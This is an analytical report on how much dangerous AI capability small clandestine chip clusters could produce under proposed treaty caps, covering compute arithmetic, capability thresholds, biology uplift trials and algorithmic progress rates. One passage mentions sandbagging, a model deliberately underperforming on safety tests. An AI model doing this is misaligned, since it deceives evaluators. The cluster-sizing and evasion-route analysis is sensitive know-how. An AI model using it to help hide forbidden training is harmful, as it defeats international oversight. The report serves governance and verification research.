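# Dangerous Capability from Small Clandestine AI Clusters

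## Caps on facility size and what a small cluster can compute

Several proposed international agreements would slow or halt the most advanced work in artificial intelligence (AI) by limiting the computing it uses. A facility-size cap limits the computing capacity that one facility may hold, or may hold without monitoring. A training-compute cap limits the total computation used to train one model. Both caps rest on the assumption that a facility below the limit, or one small enough to escape notice, cannot produce a model with hazardous capabilities. Hazardous capabilities are those that could contribute to mass harm, chiefly helping with biological or chemical weapons, hacking on a large scale, and automating AI research.

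The assumption matters most for an undeclared facility, a computing site that a party to an agreement, or someone on its territory, has not reported. Whether the assumption holds depends on how much computing a hazardous model needs and how much a small group of chips can supply. The second quantity can be calculated mostly by arithmetic.

### Training and its units

An AI model consists mainly of parameters, often billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training usually starts with random parameters, which a computer adjusts a little at a time until the model predicts its training data well. For a language model, the data is text split into tokens of a few letters each. Developers begin with pre-training on a huge, general body of data. Post-training, which is usually shorter, then teaches the model skills such as holding a conversation or working through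 a problem in steps. Fine-tuning is a form of post-training in which an existing model is trained further on a much smaller set of data. Inference means running the trained model to obtain outputs.

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication or an addition. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. The two units are easy to confuse, and confusing them leads to large errors. One good chip can perform 10^20 FLOP in a little more than a day, while reaching a speed of 10^20 FLOP/s takes a data centre with about a hundred thousand such chips.

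Because chips differ in speed, agreements need a common unit of computing capacity. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. An H100's peak speed is about 990 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. No training run keeps chips at peak speed, because they spend part of their time waiting for memory and for one another. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is called its utilisation.

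### Why the caps fall on computing

A negotiator would rather ban dangerous capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists, and a test after training may come too late to contain it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses computation as "an available proxy" for capability. (Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.) Models trained with more parameters, data and computation have tended to be more capable. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* attributes this pattern partly to scaling laws, the regularities researchers have found between a model's size, its training and its performance.

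The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. Their companion post, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, explains their numbers. It notes that a developer can estimate a run's FLOP before starting it, that outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips, and that FLOP track what a run costs. MIRI also acknowledges weaknesses in the threshold and calls its own limit "a gamble". A smaller run with better data and algorithms can beat a larger one, the effect of computation spent on post-training or inference is poorly understood, and the rules for counting FLOP still need work. Scaling laws do not solve these problems, because they forecast how well a model predicts text, which is quite different from how much it would help a weapons programme, and they assume that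 algorithms and data do not change.

A commenter on the MIRI post thought it possible that 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100, would be enough for superintelligence. The commenter argued that enforcing a limit that low would be very impractical, so a plan should not depend on it. If that number is right, none of the caps in this section would help. MIRI is betting that, with the algorithms available when an agreement starts, superintelligence requires much more compute than a handful of chips can provide in a reasonable time.

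A cap on total FLOP is not enough on its own, because inspectors can count a run's operations only if they can monitor the chips that perform it, and some chips will always be unmonitored. Scher and colleagues therefore also limit the speed of any unmonitored cluster, so that a forbidden run on one would take too long for anyone to attempt.

### Four proposals

Their draft is the strictest of the four that set numerical thresholds. Any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility that is open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Three ordinary servers of eight H100s each, in the same building, would exceed this threshold. Chips in different places also count as one cluster if fast links join them or if they work on the same task. The draft also bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training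 runs above 10^23 FLOP, and requires advance approval and monitoring for training runs of 10^22 FLOP or more.

The rule about linked chips closes a gap in an earlier American measure. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports on single data centres with a capacity of 10^20 FLOP/s and fast internal networking. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, from the law firm Fenwick, notes that training spread over several sites might never trigger such a reporting requirement.

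*A Narrow Path*, first published in October 2024 by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, is a plan to hold off extinction risk from AI for at least 20 years. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposed agreements and lists the plan's limits as a ban above 10^27 FLOP or 10^19 FLOP/s and licences from 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief from Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, applies the 10^17 FLOP/s limit to data centres and cloud providers, so that limit works as a cap on facility size.

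*Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also proposes hard limits of 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s. Developers would report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. The speed limits apply to the computation behind a model's outputs, wherever it happens, and correspond to facility sizes only if one model uses the whole site. Aguirre suggests building such a speed limit into the hardware, for instance through an approved list of connections between chips.

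In 2025, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a "pause button" for AI computing that would ban training above 10^25 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten list no limit on computing speed for this proposal.

One H100 has a 16-bit peak speed of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so a limit of 10^17 FLOP/s comes to 101 H100-equivalents. A treaty has to specify the precision, because the same limit would allow half as many chips if it referred to 8-bit speed.

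| Proposal | Ban on training above | Ban on speed above | Reports, licences or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (post-training: 10^23) | none | 10^22 FLOP; 16 H100-equivalents |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000) | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000) |
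| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none listed | none listed |

The training bans differ by a factor of a thousand, although the people proposing them broadly agree about the danger. Much of the gap comes from how large a safety margin each proposal leaves below the unknown point where danger begins. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their ban below the best models of the time, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025 that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They expected better algorithms to make a run of 10^24 FLOP more capable by the time any agreement took effect. *Taking control* (2023), by Miotti and Akash Wasil, had proposed a moratorium at the same 10^24 FLOP and noted that the vast majority of AI development at the time needed far less. Existing laws are much looser, with higher thresholds that trigger duties for developers rather than a ban.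 Another commenter on the MIRI post pointed out that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models at 10^25 FLOP and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26.

The last column of the table matters most for a clandestine programme. It gives the size of the largest site that no one has a right to inspect, which is 16 chips in one proposal, about 100 in another and about 1,000 in a third. A site that ignores the rules can be larger, up to the size at which inspectors would notice it.

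### From chips to operations

Two formulas connect a cluster to the model it could train. The first estimates the training compute of a language model:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. If a model uses only part of its parameters for each token, only that part counts. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, needs 6 × 70 billion × 2.4 trillion, or about 10^24 FLOP. With the same amount of computation, a model with 10 billion parameters could be trained on 17 trillion tokens.

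The second formula turns that total into time:

time (seconds) = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

The largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored has 16 H100s. Each chip has a peak speed of 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s when training with 8-bit numbers. At 50% utilisation, the 16 chips together perform 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second, so 10^24 operations would take 63 million seconds, or about 730 days.

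MIRI gives the same figure and remarks that a run of two years would be unprecedented and might be detected, though it also concedes that inspectors probably could not monitor clusters of 16 chips reliably. Money would not be much of an obstacle, since by MIRI's estimate a run of this size costs around a million dollars. The protection lies almost entirely in the waiting, and waiting gets shorter in direct proportion to the number of chips:

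| H100-equivalents | FLOP in one year | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 × 10^23 | 730 days | 20 years |
| 100 | 3 × 10^24 | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^25 | 12 days | 117 days |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^26 | 28 hours | 12 days |

These figures are ceilings because they assume that the chips run all year on a single job, without breakdowns or trial runs, and that a cluster of 10,000 is as efficient per chip as a cluster of 16, which takes good engineering. Memory can also limit a cluster, although Scher and colleagues judge that it matters less than speed.

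The row for 100 chips corresponds to Miotti's licensing line and the row for 1,000 to Aguirre's reporting line. A site just under Aguirre's line could perform 10^25 FLOP in four months, ten times the total that Scher and colleagues would forbid outright. The looser proposals look safer than they are when measured against their own bans. A cluster just under Miotti's licensing line performs six times as many operations per year as 16 chips, and a hazardous model would need those operations. It would still take about 300 years to reach Miotti's ban of 10^27 FLOP, while 16 chips would reach the stricter ban of 10^24 in two years, because Miotti's ban is 1,000 times higher.

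The choice of 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation is on the favourable side for whoever runs the cluster. With other values, 16 H100s need the following times to reach 10^24 FLOP:

| Precision | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,440 days | 1,830 days | 1,460 days |
| 8-bit | 1,220 days | 910 days | 730 days |

The worst case takes a little over three times as long as the best. That difference could decide whether somebody attempts a run of 10^24 FLOP, but it is small compared with the thousandfold gap between the proposed bans.

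A facility cap measured in H100-equivalents allows a cluster to do more operations as developers learn to train well at lower precision. The official score behind the unit multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision keeps the same score. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem in the training limit by counting every 8-bit operation as a full FLOP. The facility limit has no similar rule, and the step from 16 to 8 bits has already doubled the number of operations 16 unmonitored H100s can do in a given time.

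The second formula can also be solved for the minimum cluster size, the fewest chips that can produce a given capability within a given time. On the same assumptions, 10^24 FLOP within a year takes 32 H100-equivalents, and 10^25 FLOP takes 320. If better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a capability to a tenth, the minimum cluster also shrinks to a tenth, and a fixed cap on chips becomes, in effect, ten times looser.

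### Starting from nothing or from an existing model

A clandestine programme could start from an existing model instead of the random parameters assumed in the arithmetic so far. By the count of Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and no agreement can recall them. The draft therefore sets a separate, lower limit for post-training, which is meant to prevent large modifications to the old models even though people will go on using them.

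The lower limit, a ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP, is much harder to protect with a cap on chips. A cluster of sixteen H100s does not have to be declared and could reach that limit in 73 days, on the same assumptions that gave 730 days for 10^24 FLOP. It would reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring is supposed to begin, in about a week.

The other proposals handle existing models through definitions. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for changes that make an approved model more capable, whatever the FLOP involved. Aguirre's appendix on compute accounting adds up the computation used for data preparation, training and fine-tuning, and includes the computation behind earlier models whose outputs went into the new one. Under that rule, a modification that takes little computation still counts as a very large model if the original was one. This settles how the law would treat the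 modification, but the chips used to make it are no easier to find.

A small clandestine programme can therefore take several routes. It might train a general model from scratch or train one on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation). It might fine-tune an open-weight model, or run one that is already hazardous. It might also build a specialised model from DNA, protein or molecular data, with little text. Each route has its own minimum cluster size, and the 730-day figure applies only to training a general model from scratch.

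## Which AI capabilities are hazardous and how much training they have taken

A cluster's chips determine how long it needs to reach a given number of FLOP. Whether that time protects anyone depends on how many FLOP training a hazardous model takes, which nobody has measured directly. The closest substitute is an estimate of how much computation went into the models that first alarmed their own developers.

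Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are voluntary rules that tie safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It needs safeguards before release. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and needs safeguards during development too. Neither company defines its thresholds in FLOP.

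### Biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI and Anthropic both set their lower threshold at help for people with modest training. OpenAI rates a model High if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021 in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's threshold covers models that significantly help people with backgrounds such as an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results.

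The higher thresholds concern new weapons. Anthropic's applies when a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds, to develop a weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A secret state programme would already employ trained scientists, so the higher threshold better describes what it could gain from a model. However, most of the experimental evidence is about novices.

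Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to which Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic reported that the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related test tasks. It applied the safeguards as a precaution and wrote at the time that it had not yet determined whether the model required them. The safeguards included programs that check requests and answers in real time and more than 100 security controls, mainly against theft of the model's parameters. OpenAI reported in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High level in biology, and in July it applied the matching safeguards to ChatGPT agent, also as a precaution.

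Neither company publishes the training compute of its leading models, so the figure for Claude Opus 4 has to be inferred from models released around the same time. According to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, the first model with an estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Claude Opus 4 came out three months later and competed with the best models of the time. 10^26 FLOP is therefore a reasonable guess, but the true figure could easily be three times higher or lower.

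### What novices managed in the laboratory

Researchers call the advantage a model gives its user "uplift", and measure it by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet. The uplift is large on tasks done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models beat the internet-only group and sometimes beat experts. Across eight sets of tasks, the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group, according to a review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

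Laboratory work is a harder test, because much of it depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and find difficult to write down. The largest public trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received safety training but no scientific instruction. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

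Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the models made no measurable difference to the main result. Growing cells came closest to showing a clear gain. In that task, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with models also got further through the procedures, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

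That range is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned the trial around success rates of 40% with models and 19% without. At the actual rates, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore weak evidence on whether models double a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, but its results make a tenfold gain on a typical task very unlikely.

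The result still surprised most specialists. Forecasters had expected 27% of the participants with models to complete the core tasks. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). METR evaluates AI models, and one of its researchers, Luca Righetti, was a senior author of the trial. It argues that a trial's result depends on both what a model can do and what its users can get out of it, and that novices may be slow to learn how to use one. Forty per cent of the participants with models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

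A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), attributes more of the failures to the models' advice. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a library before assembling them, a choice made on a computer that takes no manual skill. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people with models as requesting the right pieces, of whom only 12 (21%) succeeded, which suggested that the laboratory work was the obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method, which raises the success rate to 41%. That is an upper estimate, because some of those who chose wrongly would no doubt have failed at the bench anyway. The models had often given bad advice, and the analysis found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same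 mistakes.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills. The trial supports them to some extent, since more than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells, a task its designers had expected to be difficult. It supports them much less on the complete process, which around 95% of both groups failed to finish even though they were given a laboratory and materials.

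The participants used models on sale in June 2025, including some older ones, and two more released in the trial's last weeks. Claude Opus 4 was among them, with its safety classifiers switched off. The model that triggered Anthropic's biology safeguards therefore produced no significant gain in finished laboratory work, at least for novices with eight weeks and little practice using it. Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger when it launched the model, but real danger may begin somewhat later. Trained users could get more from the same model, and some have tried. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, recounts five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons.

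### Large-scale hacking

OpenAI rates a model High in hacking if it removes the bottlenecks that limit attacks today, for instance by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The Critical level includes models that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them, all without human help.

Evidence about hacking needs less interpretation than evidence about biology because hacking happens on computers, so a test can come close to the real activity and a model can do the work itself instead of coaching a person. OpenAI's scores on one hacking exercise rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI said it would plan as though every new model could reach the High level.

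In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because it was much more capable than earlier models, and offered it only to selected partners for defensive work. It was the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. *How good is Mythos?* notes that the jump was smaller than it sounds, since the older Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 28 of the attack's 32 steps in the best of its ten attempts. Another outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

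Four months later, on August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra was Critical. It had given earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the lower rating of High.

Public estimates of Mythos Preview's training compute are based on Anthropic's computing supply. *My picture of the present in AI* assumes a site with 300 megawatts of power, enough for about 200,000 H100s with a combined peak speed of 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s using 8-bit numbers. Three months of training at 40% utilisation then comes to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also guessed about 10^27, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, but he too worked from Anthropic's supply, so his guess adds little independent evidence. The same article found no reliable compute estimates for recent models,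 though it notes that 10^27 fits the long-run trend.

The main uncertainty in this estimate is how much of Anthropic's capacity went into this one model. With a third of the assumed chips, the total would be about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and with twice as many for four months, it would exceed 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The estimate seems uncertain by about a factor of three in either direction.

### Automated AI research

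AI that automates AI research endangers no one directly, but it could produce the other hazards quickly. It also complicates an agreement that restricts research into better algorithms because, as MIRI observes, such restrictions would be harder to verify if many people had models able to do the research.

OpenAI sets its High level at a model that helps its researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Its Critical level is fully automated research, or several months of progress at a rate that yields a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress.

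No developer has yet reported a model that could replace its research staff, so no such model's training compute can serve as a guide. At least one model has come close to an earlier and lower threshold, the automation of entry-level research. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". How well AI agents do particular research tasks matters mainly for the know-how that a small programme needs.

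### Why training compute is a loose guide to capability

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which measures its errors on text. To estimate danger from loss, a forecaster has to link loss to test scores, and then link test scores to what people can do in the world. MIRI calls the second link notoriously difficult. It failed in the laboratory trial, where models that outscored virologists on written questions made little difference to novices' lab work.

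Developers can also make a model more capable without a much larger training run. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in steps, came from further training of DeepSeek-V3. MIRI puts R1's total at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and V3 alone had taken about 3 × 10^24. The further training, roughly 10^24 FLOP or less, turned an ordinary language model into a much better solver of mathematical and programming problems. OpenAI says it is releasing better models more often because advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". Inference, the computation used to run a model after training, also matters. OpenAI linked its models' growing skill at hacking to their ability to work on their own for longer, which takes more inference.

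Tests can underestimate what a model can do. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing and found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. OpenAI also watches for sandbagging, where a model does worse on a safety test than it would in real use. A test score is best treated as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because someone may later find a better way to use the same parameters. A model trained below a FLOP limit could therefore turn out to be hazardous without further training.

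### Compute thresholds as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these points. LawAI's paper on the subject treats a threshold as an initial filter that selects models for closer examination, with risk then judged by other methods. A threshold therefore only has to catch the dangerous models without catching too many harmless ones. Thresholds would have done this quite well so far. If the estimates above are roughly right, the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have caught both Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview. California's threshold of 10^26 would have caught Mythos Preview and come close to catching Opus 4.

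The critics' case is stronger for the years after a capability first appears. A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, most of them no longer remarkable. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Meanwhile, better methods allow models below the threshold to reach the same capability. The legal thresholds may also never have been based on an analysis of danger. A commenter on MIRI's post suspected that regulators had chosen them for political feasibility.

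Anthropic's experience also counts against precise thresholds. An early version of its policy called for tests with a safety buffer, expressed as a sixfold increase in scale, so that a model would trigger a warning well before it became dangerous. In 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one field to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. Treaty drafters are unlikely to predict the effects of a sixfold increase better than a developer with full access to its own model.

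For an undeclared facility, however, testing capability is hardly an alternative, because inspectors cannot test a model they do not know about. Chips and their power supply are physical objects that somebody may find. The critics are right that a FLOP limit is a poor measure of risk, so there is reason to set it well below the estimated danger point and to keep revising it.

### Starting figures

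The table below lists the training compute that later sections assume for each hazard, rounded to a power of ten. Each figure is for training a general model from scratch with the methods of the date shown. The last column assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, as before.

| Hazard | Assumed training compute | Methods as of | H100-equivalents to train it in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping novices with known biological or chemical weapons | 10^26 FLOP | mid-2025 | 3,200 |
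| Large-scale hacking | 10^27 FLOP | early 2026 | 32,000 |
| Automated AI research | 10^28 FLOP | end of 2026 | 320,000 |

The biology figure may be too low, because Anthropic and OpenAI acted before they were sure of the danger and the laboratory trial found little uplift from models of that generation. Both the biology and hacking figures may also be too high, because the first model to reach a dangerous capability is rarely the smallest that could. Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview are general products that write, translate and program, and a clandestine developer with a single purpose could leave out many of those abilities. The figure for AI research has the weakest support of the three and could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. It is ten times the estimate for Mythos Preview, because models of about Mythos Preview's size have helped researchers without replacing them.

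## How better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed

The starting figure for each of the three hazards applies only to a particular date, because better algorithms and training data keep lowering the training compute needed for a given capability. Software progress here means the yearly fall in that compute.

On a graph with training compute along the bottom and capability up the side, one set of methods traces a rising curve. Better methods shift the curve to the left, so that every level of capability takes less compute than before. If the curve shifts by the same factor g each year, the compute needed after t years is

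C(t) = C0 / g^t

where C0 is the compute needed at the start. Researchers write g = 3 as "3x a year". At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. The requirement halves every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g months, which comes to 7.6 months at 3x a year and 3.6 months at 10x. The minimum cluster size shrinks just as fast.

Because the formula raises g to the power t, an error in g soon matters more than any error about chips or utilisation. After three years, a rate of 3x a year cuts the compute requirement to 1/27 of its original level, while a rate of 10x a year cuts it to 1/1,000.

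### Catching up with a known capability

Frontier software progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods rather than more compute. Catch-up progress is how fast the minimum compute needed to reproduce a capability falls after someone first reaches it. A small clandestine programme depends on catch-up progress because it is trying to reproduce something a large company has already done. It knows the goal is reachable, can read whatever the leaders publish, and may be able to distil a stronger model.

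*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, 80–90% of performance came from the amount of training compute. Software mattered much more well below the frontier. The compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold among the major developers over that period, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

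Part of that fall comes from how the compute is counted. Among the major developers' models, Nvidia's Minitron 4B reached that score with the least training compute. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and distilling from it, and the count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. This hardly matters for a programme that can obtain a larger model, but one that starts from nothing would save less compute than the count suggests.

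### Two ways to measure the rate

In the more direct method, a researcher picks a capability level and finds each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The researcher plots these models' compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and draws a line through the points. If the line falls by one order of magnitude a year, reaching that capability takes 10x less compute each year.

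Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft agreement, did this in December 2025 with models from 2023 to 2025. His median across capability levels was 16x a year and his weighted average was about 60x, compared with the 3x that the draft agreement had assumed. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, gives Scher's overall judgement as 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

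The other method fits an assumed equation linking capability, compute and date to many models at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this for models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months across 231 models (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is 2.7x a year, which most people round to 3x. The estimate covers only pre-training and predates models that reason in steps, so it is best treated as a historical figure. It still influences official summaries, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) relies on a 2024 study for its figure of 2x to 6x a year.

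Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended the statistical method to newer models. They first combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models, and then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Estimating k required groups of models that differed in size but shared a recipe. There were only three such groups, all from Meta's Llama series, and their average k was 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

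Because k is in the exponent, a small change in it has a large effect. The Llama 2 models alone imply 4x a year, and the Llama 3.1 models imply 20x. Ho and colleagues also excluded models they knew to be distilled, so their main figure leaves out the compute a follower could save through distillation.

| Estimate | Models from | Method | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Statistical, pre-training only | 3x | 1.5x–64x (95%, on updated data) |
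| Ho and colleagues, main method | up to 2025 | Statistical | 6x | 1x–50x |
| Ho and colleagues, check | up to 2025 | Lines on a graph | 10x | 2x–400x |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Lines on a graph | 16x–60x | 2x–200x (80%, around 20x) |

In February 2026, Anson Ho, the first author of both statistical studies, gave a best guess of around 10x a year for software progress, including post-training. His 80% interval ran from 2x to 50x, and he said the number might change from day to day. As of late November 2026, *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, had no newer estimate of the yearly rate. Research since Ho's estimate has mostly examined where the gains come from.

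### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, in August 2025. Both took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, yet the newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and university subjects.

Different scores at equal compute show that the curve has moved, but they give the vertical distance between the old curve and the new one, while g depends on the horizontal distance, which is the difference in compute at equal scores. Anson Ho therefore describes taking the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores in older GPT models that answer without reasoning, and extending it to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The total gain is somewhere between 30x and 3,000x, or 2x to 5x a year over the time between the two models.

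The comparison probably overstates the gains from better software somewhat. Gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers, which uses extra inference compute, and by 2025 OpenAI had much stronger models whose outputs it could have used in training. Even so, the comparison gives a sense of what a small cluster can now do. On the assumptions used earlier, 16 H100s would take about seven months to perform 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

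### Weaknesses in the estimates

All of these estimates rest on few data points, because developers rarely disclose training compute and benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. This most affects estimates made by fitting a line to models' training compute and release dates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. That gap mostly reflects xAI's less efficient use of compute, but a line through the two models would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, each year.

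The choice of capability level can matter just as much. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tested this on image classifiers. For models with 60% accuracy, the compute needed halved every 7.7 months, or about 3x a year. For 88% accuracy, it apparently halved every 0.67 months, which would be more than 200,000x a year. Scher's median of 16x deserves more weight than his average of 60x because extreme values like this affect a median less.

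*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a different problem, which affects statistical models. The 2024 estimate assumes that software quality depends only on the date, so that every laboratory has equally good methods at any moment. In reality some are ahead, and a laboratory's methods may affect how much compute it decides to use. If laboratories with good methods also tend to train the largest models, the estimate will attribute to compute gains that came from software. If laboratories with poor methods compensate by using more compute, the estimate will err in the opposite direction. Anson Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper, and says that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. If the exponential rate were a ninth of the one that produces 3x a year, the annual gain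 would be only 1.13x.

Mertens and colleagues partly answer the objection by estimating a separate efficiency for each major developer. They estimate that the efficiency gain shared by all developers was 7.5x between models from around spring 2023 and models from late 2024, or roughly 3.5x a year. This is close to the old figure, but the analysis leaves out reasoning models and relies on outsiders' guesses of how much compute several proprietary models used.

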